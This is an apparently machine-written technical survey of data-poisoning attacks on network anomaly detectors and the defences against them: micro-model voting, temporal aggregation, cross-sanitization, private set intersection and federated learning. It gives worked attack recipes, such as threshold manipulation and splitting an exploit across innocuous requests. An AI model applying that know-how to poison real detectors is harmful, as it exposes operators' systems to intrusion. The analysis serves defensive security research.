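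A drift detector can still hinder an attacker. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested poisoning on malware classifiers paired with drift detectors. In their setup, an analyst inspects the samples that have drifted most, usually 500, so a malicious file has to pass as harmless and also stay out of the inspected group. Some attacks that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the drift detector.

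### Telling the detector about software changes

Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a legitimate change from an attack that slowly spreads through most of the micro-models. But when the change comes from new software or files, someone made it deliberately, so the detector can get the missing information from that source.

Locasto, Cretu and colleagues argue in *Post–Patch Retraining for Host–Based Anomaly Detection* that the model should be updated only after such approved changes, because a patient attacker can exploit gradual retraining. Their detector watches the sequence of function calls inside a program. A software patch would come with a "model patch", a list of the calls and values that the detector should now expect. The idea is practical only if patches change little, so the researchers read 11 security patches. Nine made fewer than ten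 changes each to the order of operations and the data passed between functions. One patch for the file-sharing program Samba made 138. The researchers did not run the patched programs, and they had not yet built a tool to write model patches.

*Keep your friends close* (Stavrou, Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to the files and databases behind a web server. Ciocarlie describes a trial with 23,879 fixed files on www1. The detector kept a separate model for each file, which was a set of n-grams for a web page and a short digital fingerprint for anything else. Building all the models took eight and a half minutes, and a change to one file would require rebuilding only that file's model. On 24 hours of real traffic, the detector correctly matched every legitimate reply to a legitimate request. It raised alerts for malformed requests and requests for files that did not exist.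 For pages that a program generates from a database, the researchers only proposed an approach.

Maggi and colleagues' detector reads each page that the web application sends out. The links and forms on the page show which requests should come next. For example, if a new version of a forum adds a time-zone field, the field appears in the form before any user can fill it in. The detector creates a model for any new address or field. Where a form offers a fixed list of choices, it also learns which values are allowed.

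They tested this on traffic from 823 web applications by inserting artificial changes.

| Type of change | Alerts without reading the pages | Alerts with reading the pages |
|---|---|---|
| New sequence of pages | 6,749 | 0 |
| New field | 6,750 | 0 |
| New kind of value in an existing field | 5,785 | 4,821 |
| Total | 19,284 | 4,821 |

False alerts fell by 75%. The two zeros are less impressive because the researchers also edited the outgoing pages to show the changes they had inserted. A real application may build its links and forms with scripts that run in the user's browser, and the detector did not interpret scripts.

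The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the application. Maggi and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to take over the server to plant a misleading link, and that the detector would flag the attempt. That seems too optimistic for sites that publish their users' links. On a forum, an attacker could post a link with attack code in one of its fields, and the detector might then treat that code as a normal value. The request that posts the link could still raise an alert, but a free-text field accepts almost anything. The researchers did not test this case.

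Announcements also don't cover changes in what users do. If a popular site links to an obscure page, the traffic changes even though the software and the files stay the same. An operator would still need rolling updates to handle such changes.

### Poisoning the calibration itself

An outsider who can send training data can also influence the calculations that set g and V. Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues did not test such an attack, so the following analysis relies on their formulas.

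The slice length looks hard to manipulate. Repeating old content has no effect, because L counts only distinct n-grams. A steady stream of new content would end the slice after 2 hours 40 minutes at most, as calculated above. To keep a slice open longer, an attacker would have to send bursts large enough to keep the standard deviation above 0.1, increasing the slice's distinct content by about half every 100 minutes. Stretching a slice to a full day would take nearly 200 times the normal amount of distinct content, which an operator should notice. But an attacker hardly needs to change the slice length, because no slice is shorter than 100 minutes and one packet every hour and a half is therefore enough to put a packet in every slice.

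The voting threshold is more vulnerable because it depends only on the disputed packets, which are few. Suppose 25 micro-models with equal votes disagree on 1,000 packets. Three micro-models flag 700 of them (a score of 0.12), and 22 flag the other 300 (0.88). The table shows p(V) − V in three situations, with the largest value in each column in bold.

| V | No attacker | 4,000 copies of a harmless odd request, spread over 13 slices | 9,000 random packets, all different |
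|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | **0.58** | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| 0.48 | 0.22 | **0.46** | −0.41 |
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.78 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.04 | **0.04** |

With no attacker, the method chooses V = 0.12, and an attack has to be in 22 of the 25 slices to survive. The attacker's harmless requests score 0.48, because they are missing from the training data of 12 micro-models, and they raise V to the same value. An attack then needs to be in only 13 slices. The maximum falls from 0.58 to 0.46, which is too small a drop to be much of a warning. On www1, the attacker would have to send at most about ten packets a minute. The code printed in Ciocarlie's thesis chooses V from the first fifth of the data, so the attacker could concentrate most of the requests there.

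The random packets do more damage. Each is accepted only by the micro-model from its own slice, so it scores 0.96, and V rises to 0.96. Every packet in the window is accepted by at least its own slice's micro-model, so the vote removes nothing. The weak maximum of 0.04 should alert the operator, but a program that ignored it would stop cleaning the data. A fixed upper limit on V would help in both cases. Watching for sudden jumps in V would help less, because V also changed abruptly in the 2009 trial without such an attack.

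The closest research on how poisoning affects a model's settings concerns classifiers trained on labeled data. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021) criticizes earlier studies for treating a classifier's settings as fixed, since poison can change the settings as well as the fitted model. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) models an attacker who knows how the defender chooses these settings.

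Tests of anomaly detectors often leave this possibility out. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, contaminated the training data of 11 detectors but set the alarm thresholds on separate data that they left untouched. They did this to isolate the effect on the model, but note that this choice may understate how badly a detector would fail in practice.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured how contamination affects an alarm threshold, but only when the contamination is accidental. The method compares each new item's anomaly score with the scores of a reference set. With 1,000 reference items and a target false positive rate of 1%, it flags a new item if at most nine reference items score at least as high. If attacks in the reference set have the highest scores, a new attack has to score higher than most of them to be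 flagged. On six image datasets with 5% contamination, the method would have detected almost twice as many outliers with a clean reference set.

Removing the highest-scoring 5% without checking them also removed normal items, and the false positive rate rose to 3.6%. Having a person label just the 50 highest-scoring items and removing only the real outliers recovered most of the lost detections and kept the false positive rate at 0.8%. But this method relies on outliers scoring higher than normal items. An attacker could choose low-scoring items, which would not be among the 50 labeled and could push the false positive rate above its target.

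## When the same poison appears in most slices

The micro-model vote removes an attack only if most slices do not contain it. Cretu and colleagues tested the opposite case, a long-lasting training attack, by putting the same packet into every slice.

### One packet in every slice

The packet came from mirela, one of the four phpBB attacks in the recordings. Cretu and colleagues added it to every three-hour slice and to the separate block of traffic that the micro-models then voted on. They used Anagram with weighted votes and V = 0.35.

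| Server | Detection rate, no added poison | Detection rate, poisoned | False positive rate, no added poison | False positive rate, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 100% | 29.29% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| www | 100% | 38.27% | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| lists | 100% | 35.80% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

On www1 the poisoned detector caught 29 of the 99 attack packets. The false positive rate stayed the same or fell slightly, so an operator who watched only the number of alerts would have noticed nothing wrong. The attack needed only about a hundred copies over 300 hours, plus one in the block that the micro-models voted on.

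The researchers do not say which attacks the missed packets belonged to. Some may have come from the other three attacks, because all four target the same forum software and Anagram accepts a packet if at least 60% of its n-grams appeared in the training data. Mirela may also have been an unusually effective poison. When the researchers poisoned each server with each of the four attacks in turn, the average detection rate was between 45% and 52%.

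An attack in every slice scores zero, so it would pass the vote at any threshold, even V = 0. The test therefore shows that the vote can fail, but not how little poison is enough to make it fail.

### Attack code that changes with every copy

The vote did much better against polymorphic code, which has different bytes in each copy. Cretu and colleagues used CLET, a program that rewrites attack code in this way, to make 2,100 samples of shellcode (the code that an attack runs on a machine it has broken into). They put 20 samples into each of 100 slices from www1 and the remaining 100 samples into the block to be cleaned.

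Every micro-model flagged all 100 samples. On average, 82% of a sample's n-grams were new to the micro-models, about twice Anagram's 40% limit. The final detector performed exactly as it had without the shellcode.

Every slice contained poison in this test too, but no two samples were the same, so a micro-model that had learned 20 of them still did not recognize the next one. Changing the code each time helps an attack get past a list of signatures, but it also prevents a detector from learning the attack as normal.

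The result covers one program and only the shellcode. A complete attack usually has parts that cannot change, such as the address of the vulnerable script. If 70% of a packet stays the same from copy to copy, only about 30% of the next copy will be new to a micro-model trained on an earlier one, and the micro-model will accept it. An attack like that could pass the vote as mirela did.

### How many slices an attacker has to reach

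If all votes count equally, and clean micro-models always flag an attack while poisoned ones never do, the attack passes when it appears in at least a fraction 1 − V of the slices. The table shows the number of slices this requires when each slice covers three hours.

| Micro-models | V | Slices the attacker needs | Time those slices cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, fixed | 0.35 | 65 | 195 hours |
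| 25, rolling | 0.35 | 17 | 51 hours |
| 25, rolling | 0.02 | 25 | 75 hours |

The two rolling cases use the thresholds that the automatic method chose for www1 and for lists. An attacker who sends one packet every 90 minutes reaches every slice and needs only 34 packets to cover 51 hours.

With a rolling set, the attacker can stop poisoning the data before launching the real attack. At V = 0.35, eight clean slices can follow the 17th poisoned slice before the number of poisoned slices among the latest 25 drops below 17. If V does not change, the poisoned model therefore stays in use for 27 hours after the last poisoned slice. At V = 0.02, a single clean slice removes the attack from the next model, so the attacker has only three hours.

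A threshold this strict can also remove harmless traffic, such as visits to a page that people open only during the day. A script that sends poison can run all night, so poison can easily be more regular than much of the traffic that the operator wants to keep.

### How much poison each slice needs

One copy of an attack in a slice is enough to poison the Anagram micro-model trained on it. At the traffic rates in the 2008 tests, 25 three-hour slices on www1 hold about 575,000 packets. Seventeen copies of the attack would make up about one packet in 34,000, far too few to notice by volume.

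Wang and colleagues proposed a variant of Anagram that divides each packet into parts in a secret, random way and models each part separately. They hoped this would hinder both mimicry and training attacks. The secret division should make mimicry harder, because the attacker cannot tell where to put the padding. But an attacker who sends the same packet during training and again later does not need to know how the detector divides it, because the detector divides both copies the same way.

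Volume matters more for Payl, which learns averages. In the earlier example, a byte value makes up 1% of a normal payload and 21% of the attack payload. The table shows how far the attack is from the slice's average on that byte value when the slice contains 200 normal packets of the same length as the attack.

| Copies of the attack in the slice | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
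|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 1.0 |

One copy per slice still leaves the attack far from normal. Payl adds up the distances for all 256 byte values, so the attack may pass even if some byte frequencies are still a few standard deviations from the mean. Even so, the attacker probably needs dozens of copies per slice. Fifty copies in each of 17 slices would be 850 packets, compared with 17 for Anagram.

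An attacker who can choose the packet's length can avoid most of this effort. If no other packet in the slice has that length, a single copy determines Payl's whole profile for that length. Cretu and colleagues ran the long-lasting attack only against Anagram, not Payl.

### A guarantee based on how long an attack lasts

Most proven defenses against poisoning set a limit on the number of poisoned items. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023; not the Wang who built Anagram) point out that this limit is often around 0.1% of the data or less, and that an attacker who can post content online can simply post more. They instead limit the attack in time and allow any number of poisoned items. The attacker may also remove items, for example by blocking other people's uploads, but cannot set timestamps.

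They measure time in whole periods, such as months, and define two quantities:

- **Earliness** is the number of periods from the first poisoned item to the end of data collection, counting both.
- **Duration** is the number of periods from the first poisoned item to the last, counting both.

For example, if data collection ends in month 10 and the attacker poisons months 3 to 5, the earliness is 8 and the duration is 3.

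Their defense, temporal aggregation, resembles a micro-model vote but uses classifiers trained on labeled data. At the end of each period, the operator trains one new classifier on data from the latest n periods. The latest k classifiers vote on each new item, which receives the label with the most votes.

Wang and Feizi prove that the result of a vote cannot change if the winning label has a large enough lead. Let y be the winning label and y′ any other label. Take any block of τ + n − 1 consecutive classifiers and count only the votes outside it. No attack with a duration of τ or less can change the result if, for every y′ and every position of the block,

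votes for y ≥ votes for y′ + min(τ + n − 1, k) + t

where t is 1 if a tie would go to y′ and 0 if it would go to y.

The proof works by counting the classifiers that an attack can affect. An attack confined to τ consecutive periods affects only classifiers whose training data overlaps those periods. Each classifier covers n periods, so the attack can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers in a row. In the worst case, the attacker switches all of these classifiers' votes to y′. If y still wins, no poison within those periods could have changed the result, regardless of its content or amount.

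If all k classifiers agree, the attacker can switch τ + n − 1 votes and the other k − (τ + n − 1) stay the same. The result therefore survives as long as

τ + n − 1 < k/2

With 24 classifiers that each cover one month, a unanimous vote withstands any attack of up to 11 months. If each covers six months, the limit falls to six months, because every poisoned month then affects six classifiers. With 12 months each, even a one-month attack affects half of the votes.

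The researchers tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, sorted into 41 categories. For each of the last 35 months, they predicted the category of every headline using only data from earlier months. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time.

With k = 24 and n = 1, a sizable share of the predictions were both correct and provably safe against attacks lasting as long as six to nine months. For attacks that began shortly before the end of data collection, the limit was eight to 11 months. The second guarantee is easier to achieve because these attacks can affect only the newest classifiers, while the first must cover attacks at any point in the two years.

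The researchers calculated these figures by counting votes and did not carry out any attacks. They assumed the headlines were clean, but the theorem also works on data that may already contain poison. In that case, it gives the shortest past attack that could have changed a prediction.

Concept drift limits how many classifiers an operator can usefully add with this method. More classifiers give better protection, but the additional ones are older, so the method protects best where the subject changes slowly. For world news, accuracy fell from 59.00% with a classifier trained on the latest month to 25.56% with one trained on the latest year, while for travel it rose from 52.30% to 62.26%.

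### Related guarantees from 2024 to 2026

Temporal aggregation builds on deep partition aggregation, which divides the training data into parts without using time and trains one classifier on each part. Each poisoned item falls into only one part and can change only one vote, so the vote can withstand a limited number of poisoned items. A vote among time slices gives the same protection, because an attack needs at least 65 copies to reach 65 slices. With time slices, an attacker who has enough copies must also wait for the slices to pass.

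The operator could instead assign packets to parts by a hash, a fixed calculation on the packet's content. Identical copies of an attack would then all fall into the same part, however long the attacker kept sending them. But changing a single byte would usually move a copy to a different part while leaving nearly all its n-grams the same, so hashing would stop only an attacker who didn't vary the copies.

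*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends deep partition aggregation to networks of linked items. The proof only requires a limit on how many parts each poisoned item can affect, so the items don't have to be independent. This matters for web traffic, where one request often leads to the next.

The basic guarantee is pessimistic because it counts every classifier that the poison reaches as compromised. That is realistic for Anagram, since one copy is enough to poison it, but a few copies may have no effect on Payl. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the guarantee by calculating how much poison each classifier can withstand. With robust classifiers, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. The calculation covers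 only attacks that change labels, and an anomaly detector's training data has no labels, but the result suggests that choosing a more robust detector may help more than splitting the data further.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies partition voting to language models, with a separate vote on each next word. It also calculates a joint guarantee for a group of predictions. The attacker must split a fixed number of poisoned items among the partitions, and the split that best changes one prediction may not be the best for another. The worst result for the group can therefore be milder than the separate worst cases suggest.

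*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) criticizes partition methods because they can require thousands of models and thousands of times as much data as a single classifier. It describes an alternative that takes, in the simplest case, about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Computation is a smaller problem for micro-models. In the 2009 trial on www1, Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues built and saved a new one in 7.34 seconds, and the older ones could stay in use.

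Temporal aggregation gives no guarantee once an attack lasts longer than the limit. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (*Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, 2025) study an attacker who can continue indefinitely. Their model learns from one item at a time, and each item has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, who has seen everything the model has learned so far. They calculate an upper bound on the long-run average damage.

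Estimating an average shows why such a limit can exist. Suppose the estimate moves a small step toward each new value, 1% of the values are poisoned, and no poisoned value can lie more than 10 standard deviations from the true mean. The estimate then shifts by at most 0.1 standard deviations on average, however long the poisoning continues, but Anagram has no comparable limit.

Bose and colleagues worked out their guarantee for estimating a mean and for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. The guarantee also requires a fixed limit on what a poisoned item can look like. A detector has no such limit if it accepts whatever falls inside a boundary that moves at each retraining.

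### What the time guarantee covers in a micro-model vote

The same argument applies to the micro-models' decision about each packet. Let S be the packet's score without the attack. If the attack reaches m of N slices and all votes are equal, it can change at most m votes, so the score stays between S − m/N and S + m/N. The vote is certain to remove the packet if

S − m/N > V

With V = 0.35, the vote removes a packet that all 25 micro-models would flag if trained on clean slices, as long as the attack reaches no more than 16 slices. If each slice is three hours long, the vote therefore handles every attack shorter than 45 hours, however many packets the attacker sends.

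This guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot influence the vote weights or the threshold V, so an operator who wants it should use equal weights and a fixed V.

The guarantee also does not cover the detector that the operator deploys. In temporal aggregation, the classifiers vote on every new item, whereas in sanitization they vote only on the training data, and the operator then trains a new detector on the data they kept. An attacker can exploit this final training step without getting any complete copy of the attack past the vote.

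Suppose an attack contains 300 5-grams that are new to the site. The attacker cuts it into three overlapping pieces and hides each piece in a long, otherwise ordinary request, which requires three packets and less than a minute. Each request has about 100 new n-grams and 300 familiar ones, so the new share is about 0.25, below Anagram's threshold of 0.4. Every micro-model therefore accepts all three requests, and they stay in the training data. The final model learns all the pieces, so the complete attack then scores zero.

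Cretu and colleagues did not test this attack, but it follows from how Anagram scores packets. The pieces do not have to work as attacks, which makes them easy to disguise. In 2006, Wang and colleagues padded working attack packets with long, normal web addresses and found that at least 15–20% of each packet still had to be attack code. Anagram caught those packets, but with a threshold of 0.4 it would let through a packet with only 20% new n-grams. Deleting the abnormal model's n-grams from the sanitized model would help only if a complete copy of the attack had also been in the training data and the vote had removed it.

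One remedy is to have the micro-models vote on live traffic too, as in temporal aggregation. Three packets sent within a minute would normally fall into one slice and affect only one vote. But the operator would have to check each packet against 25 or 100 models instead of one, and false alarms would probably rise because each micro-model is trained on only a few hours of traffic.

### Slow poison and legitimate change

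Voting on live traffic would still not stop an attacker who keeps going long enough. The limit that Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 still applies, because the attacker can introduce changes no faster than legitimate drift.

Suppose requests for a new page and copies of an attack each arrive once an hour for three days. Because their timing and frequency are the same, a vote that keeps one will also keep the other. If the vote rejects both, the detector will never adapt to anything new. The two kinds of request differ in content, but that helps only a defender who already has some way to recognize an attack.

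Cretu-Ciocarlie and colleagues note that the attacker would have to know, guess or find by trial and error how quickly the model adapts, but this would do little to stop someone who keeps sending one packet an hour.

The operator could send a random sample of the training packets to a shadow sensor. This works against an attacker who sends a lot of traffic. A sample of one packet in 1,000 would almost certainly include a copy of the poison if there were 10,000 copies among 575,000 packets, but the chance falls to 1.7% if there were only 17.

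Checking the packets the micro-models disagree about would work better, particularly if the operator checks identical packets only once. Few packets on www1 were disputed, and an attack in 17 of 25 slices would be among them. But once the attack is in all 25 slices, every micro-model accepts it, so the operator has to find it before then. After that, abnormal models from other sites may still expose the attack if it was rare enough there for the vote to remove it.

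## Using what other sites have flagged

Cretu and colleagues proposed that sites exchange their abnormal models and use them to clean their own training data a second time, to catch attacks that pass the vote at one site but not at another. They called this cross-sanitization. The idea came from fraud detection, where an earlier project, JAM, had found that banks caught more fraud when they combined their models of fraudulent transactions.

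### Why sites exchange abnormal models and not normal ones

A site can learn little from another site's normal traffic. If it merged a partner's normal model with its own, it would start accepting requests that its users never make, along with any attacks the partner's model had learned as normal. But an attack has to fit the software it exploits, so it looks much the same wherever that software runs.

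Boggs and colleagues measured the difference on the web servers of Columbia and George Mason University. They stored each model as a Bloom filter and compared two filters by the share of all set bits that they had in common. Over eight weeks, normal models of the same server shared more than 40% of their bits, but normal models from the two universities shared only 3.00%. The abnormal models from the two universities shared 10.14%. Some of that overlap probably comes from harmless requests that are rare everywhere, such as those from the Microsoft Office plug-in, but the rest suggests that the servers received some of the same attacks.

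A second George Mason server had no more in common with the first than with Columbia's server, so a large organization could exchange models among its own servers and avoid sending data to outsiders.

### Two ways to use a partner's abnormal model

Direct differencing deletes from a site's sanitized model everything that also appears in a partner's abnormal model:

M_cross = M_san − ∪(M_abn,i ∩ M_san)

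Here M_san is the site's sanitized model, M_abn,i is the abnormal model from partner i, and M_cross is the result. With Anagram, this means deleting the shared n-grams. The method works only for models made of separable parts, which rules out models such as Payl's averages.

Indirect differencing goes back to the training packets and works with any detector:

1. Test each packet in the training data against the site's own sanitized model, and continue with those it accepts.
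2. Test these packets against every partner's abnormal model.
3. If at least one abnormal model recognizes a packet, move the packet to the abnormal data. Otherwise keep it.
4. Train a new detector on the packets kept.

The site needs a rule for when a packet matches an abnormal model. Anagram normally accepts a packet if at most 40% of its n-grams are new. Cretu and colleagues raised this threshold to 60% for the abnormal models, so a packet matches if the model contains at least 40% of its n-grams.

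Here is an example with 3-grams, leaving out the "GET" at the start of each request. Site A sells gadgets, and its training data contains "/gadgets" and the attack "/cmd=wget", which an attacker sent so steadily that it passed the vote. At site B, the vote removed one copy of the same attack and a harmless request for "/budget", a page that few people open. B's abnormal model therefore contains all seven 3-grams of the attack, as well as "dge" and three others from "/budget".

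Direct differencing removes eight of the 12 3-grams in A's model. Seven of them, including "get", belong to the attack, but "get" and the eighth, "dge", both occur in "/gadgets". Indirect differencing moves the attack packet to the abnormal data and keeps "/gadgets", because only two of the six 3-grams in "/gadgets" are in B's abnormal model. The table shows A's scores, with 0.4 as the threshold for an alert.

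| Request at site A | Before | After direct differencing | After indirect differencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| /gadgets (in the training data) | 0 of 6 new = 0 | 2 of 6 new = 0.33 | 0 of 6 new = 0 |
| /gadgetry (new but harmless) | 2 of 7 new = 0.29 | 4 of 7 new = 0.57 | 2 of 7 new = 0.29 |
| /cmd=wget (the attack) | 0 of 7 new = 0 | 7 of 7 new = 1 | 6 of 7 new = 0.86 |

Both methods expose the attack, but direct differencing also produces a false alarm for "/gadgetry".

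### The test on three servers

Cretu and colleagues tested both methods with Anagram on the three Columbia servers. They poisoned one server at a time with each of the four phpBB attacks and left the other two clean. The poisoned server then received the abnormal models of the other two. The rates in the table are averages over the four attacks.

| | www1 | www | lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, poisoned | 44.94% | 51.78% | 47.53% |
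| Detection rate after either method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate, poisoned | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| False positive rate, direct | 0.24% | 0.71% | 0.48% |
| False positive rate, indirect | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| N-grams removed, direct | 64,777 | 44,180 | 6,655 |
| N-grams removed, indirect | 231 | 201 | 179 |
| Time, direct | 14 s | 26 s | 17 s |
| Time, indirect | 1,967 s | 1,732 s | 686 s |

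Direct differencing more than doubled the false positive rate on www1, adding about 1,100 false alerts in 100 hours, because it removed too many n-grams from the model. Indirect differencing removed about 200 n-grams from each model, while direct differencing removed 280 times as many on www1 and 15% of the model on lists. Most of the n-grams that direct differencing removed must have come from ordinary traffic that happened to be rare at a partner. Ciocarlie later reported lower false positive rates for lists, 0.10% before direct differencing and 0.16% after, so the size of the increase on that server is uncertain.

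Indirect differencing took up to 33 minutes, which is acceptable for a model that the operator replaces every few hours. It also requires the site to keep its raw training packets, whereas direct differencing needs only the models.

Indirect differencing, the slower method, is not better against every attack, though. In the attack described earlier, the poisoner hides three pieces of an attack in long, ordinary requests. If a partner has flagged the complete attack, direct differencing deletes all of its n-grams, whichever packets they came from. Indirect differencing would probably keep all three packets, because only a quarter of each packet's n-grams belong to the attack and a match requires 40%.

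The detection rates were perfect under favorable conditions. All four attacks had occurred in the traffic of all three servers, and the two partners were clean, so their abnormal models already contained what the poisoned server needed to identify the attacks. The test shows that a site can remove an attack its partners have flagged, but not how often partners will have flagged one.

### Which attacks a partner can expose

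Cross-sanitization requires at least one partner that received the attack and whose vote removed it. An attacker can defeat cross-sanitization by poisoning every partner or only one site.

Cretu and colleagues argue that poisoning every partner would take a lot of knowledge and resources, since the attacker would have to identify all of them and attack them over the same period. Ciocarlie adds that this would take a lot of resources even with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the partners might notice the same source addresses.

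However, poisoning many sites takes little traffic. With 25 rolling micro-models and V = 0.35, an attacker needs about 34 packets over 51 hours to poison Anagram at one site. Doing the same to 10,000 web servers would take fewer than two packets a second, so the attacker could poison every likely partner without knowing who they are. Partners would be harder to poison together if they used different thresholds, because an attack that passes the vote at V = 0.35 may fail at V = 0.02.

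An attacker who wants to break into one particular site can more easily send the poison only to that site. The partner sites can then help only if another attacker has used the same attack code against them. That is quite likely for an attack on popular forum software, but not for one that exploits a flaw in a bank's own application.

Two sites may receive the same attack at different times. In the eight-week trial by Boggs and colleagues, an alert at one university preceded the matching alert at the other by ten and a half days on average, although the shortest gap was under two minutes. A rolling set of 25 micro-models covers only about three days of traffic, so sites would need to keep old abnormal models for weeks.

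### Matching alerts between universities

Boggs and colleagues applied the same idea to live traffic. Each server sent the others the requests that its detector had flagged. The system reported an attack if at least 80% of the n-grams in a local alert also appeared in another server's alert and the two requests were similar in length. A request that was merely rare at one site would usually have no match elsewhere.

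This reduced the number of new distinct alerts at Columbia from about 83 a day to about four. Over 47 days, the two servers found 263 distinct attacks and raised 13 distinct false alarms. Requiring a match of only 60% increased these totals to 362 attacks and 23 false alarms.

The researchers got these results after a training week in which they recorded every match and set the system to ignore it from then on. They argue that this gives an attacker no advantage, because an attack seen that week would already have succeeded. But an attacker could use that week to send an attack on software that neither server has installed yet, and the system would ignore the same attack after one of them installed it.

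Matching alerts also can't replace clean training data. A detector that has learned an attack as normal doesn't alert on it, so with only two servers, poisoning either one hides the attack from both. The researchers used abnormal models from the other server to clean the training data, but left attacks on a single site to other defenses.

### Partners who lie

A partner can put anything into its abnormal model, including requests that are common at another site. That site will then delete those requests from its own model and raise alerts on its ordinary users. Both methods allow this because one partner's abnormal model is enough to remove an item. Cretu and colleagues recognized the danger but left it outside the scope of their work. They suggested that reputation systems, or methods that tolerate some dishonest members, might help later. They also noted that an attacker could take over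 a partner that was honest when it joined.

With Anagram, a false abnormal model can only remove n-grams, so it can cause false alarms but cannot make the detector accept an attack. A partner that sends an empty model withholds its information but does no other harm.

A site could require several partners to flag an item before deleting it. If it expects at most two of them to be hostile, it could require three flags, so that at least one comes from an honest partner. This would also protect pages that are popular at one site and rare at another. But the site would then delete an attack only if it had reached at least three partners without poisoning them.

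Boggs and colleagues' results suggest how many attacks this might miss. With a third server added in December 2010, the system found 89 distinct attacks in the 12 days after the training week when it required alerts from two servers. When it required alerts from all three, it raised no false alarms in those 12 days but found only eight attacks. A shadow sensor could settle some of the disputed cases instead, but it would require more computation.

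### Keeping the shared data private

Flagged requests often contain search terms, names or other personal data, so sites may not want to share them openly. Boggs and colleagues sent only Bloom filters, about two kilobytes per alert. They cite earlier work as showing that nobody can feasibly extract the original content from these filters.

That seems too optimistic for short n-grams. To compare alerts, a partner has to know how the filter stores them, so it can also test any other string. If requests use about 50 different characters, there are some 300 million possible 5-grams, and an ordinary computer could try them all. The partner could then join overlapping matches to recover much of a short request.

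Cryptography offers stronger protection. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a way for institutions to find the internet addresses that have contacted at least t of them without revealing the rest. In the simpler of two versions, the institutions share a secret key, and each converts every address in its log into a point on a curve that depends on the address and the key. A central computer that does not have the key collects the points. It takes t points to determine a curve, so the computer can detect when t institutions have submitted the same address, but fewer points reveal nothing about an address. It then reports to each institution which of its entries matched.

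They tested the protocol on a week of logs from 54 Canadian research and educational institutions, with t set to 3. An average of 33 institutions took part in each hourly run. The central computer, a server with 80 processor cores, took 170 seconds on average and 438 seconds at most, while an earlier method would have taken days.

In principle, sites could use the same protocol to find n-grams that several of them have flagged, which would also enforce the rule that a flag from one partner is not enough. The abnormal model for www1 contained 2.29 million n-grams, about 16 times as many as the largest list in an average run. The protocol's running time grows in proportion to the number of items, so a run might take 45 minutes.

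Arpaci and colleagues assume that every member follows the protocol. A dishonest member could submit guesses to learn what others have seen, or false entries to help push a harmless item over the threshold.

### Training one detector together

In federated learning, members train a single detector together without exchanging their data. Each member trains a copy on its own data and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters, called an update. The server averages the updates, sends out the new model, and repeats the process. This suits members with similar normal data, such as water plants of the same design. But because they share a model of what is normal, a hostile member can teach everyone's detector to accept an attack, which a cross-sanitization partner cannot do.

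*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research. The test divided a stretch of normal operation into ten consecutive periods and treated each as a separate member. Three hostile members inserted recordings of certain attacks into their training data. The shared detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data and raises an alarm when it reconstructs something badly.

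The researchers compared seven ways of combining the updates, most of them designed to limit the influence of hostile members, and ran each one 20 times. The last column shows the average drop in the detection rate for the chosen attacks, counting only runs where the rate fell by at least one percentage point.

| How the server combines updates | Hostile updates used | Detection lost (percentage points) |
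|---|---|---|
| Averages them all | 100% | 11.7 |
| Shrinks oversized updates, then averages | 100% | 8.2 |
| Takes the median of each parameter | 100% | 6.2 |
| Drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, then averages | 34% | 7.0 |
| Gives less weight to members whose updates stay alike (FoolsGold) | 66% | 10.6 |
| Compares updates with one from its own clean data (FLTrust) | 22% | 2.2 |
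| Uses only the update closest to its neighbors (Krum) | 0% | 8.4 |

Krum rejected every hostile update, and its loss comes from relying on a single member's data. FLTrust did best, but it needs clean data, which the defender usually lacks. The other methods look for updates that differ from the majority, and an update from poisoned data may not stand out when honest plants also differ from one another.

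An operator could easily have overlooked the damage because the detector's overall F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real, barely changed. With plain averaging, it was 0.771 without the hostile members and 0.773 with them. The chosen attacks were also hard to detect even without the hostile members. Their average detection rate over all 20 runs fell from 19.8% to 13.3%.

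Nijsse and colleagues therefore check the training data itself against physical rules. For example, the water level in a tank has to match the flow in and out, and a running pump has to move water. The program learns nine such rules from clean recordings and rejects a member's data if more than 1% of the rows break any of them. In tests on three water systems, it rejected none of the 25 honest data sets.

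Attackers who knew the rules could adjust their sensor readings to satisfy them, and 38 of 60 adjusted data sets passed. But the adjustment also weakened the poison. Across five of the seven ways of combining updates, the adjustment and the check together recovered 78% of the lost detection (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). This figure comes only from SWaT, where the researchers had expanded the rules from five to nine after the smaller set missed a ten-hour attack, so it may somewhat overstate the benefit.

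Members can prove that their data passes without revealing it, using a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. A proof covering 32 randomly chosen rows out of 1,024 took 12 seconds. But nothing yet ties a member's update to the data in the proof, so a hostile member could submit a proof for clean data and train on poisoned data.

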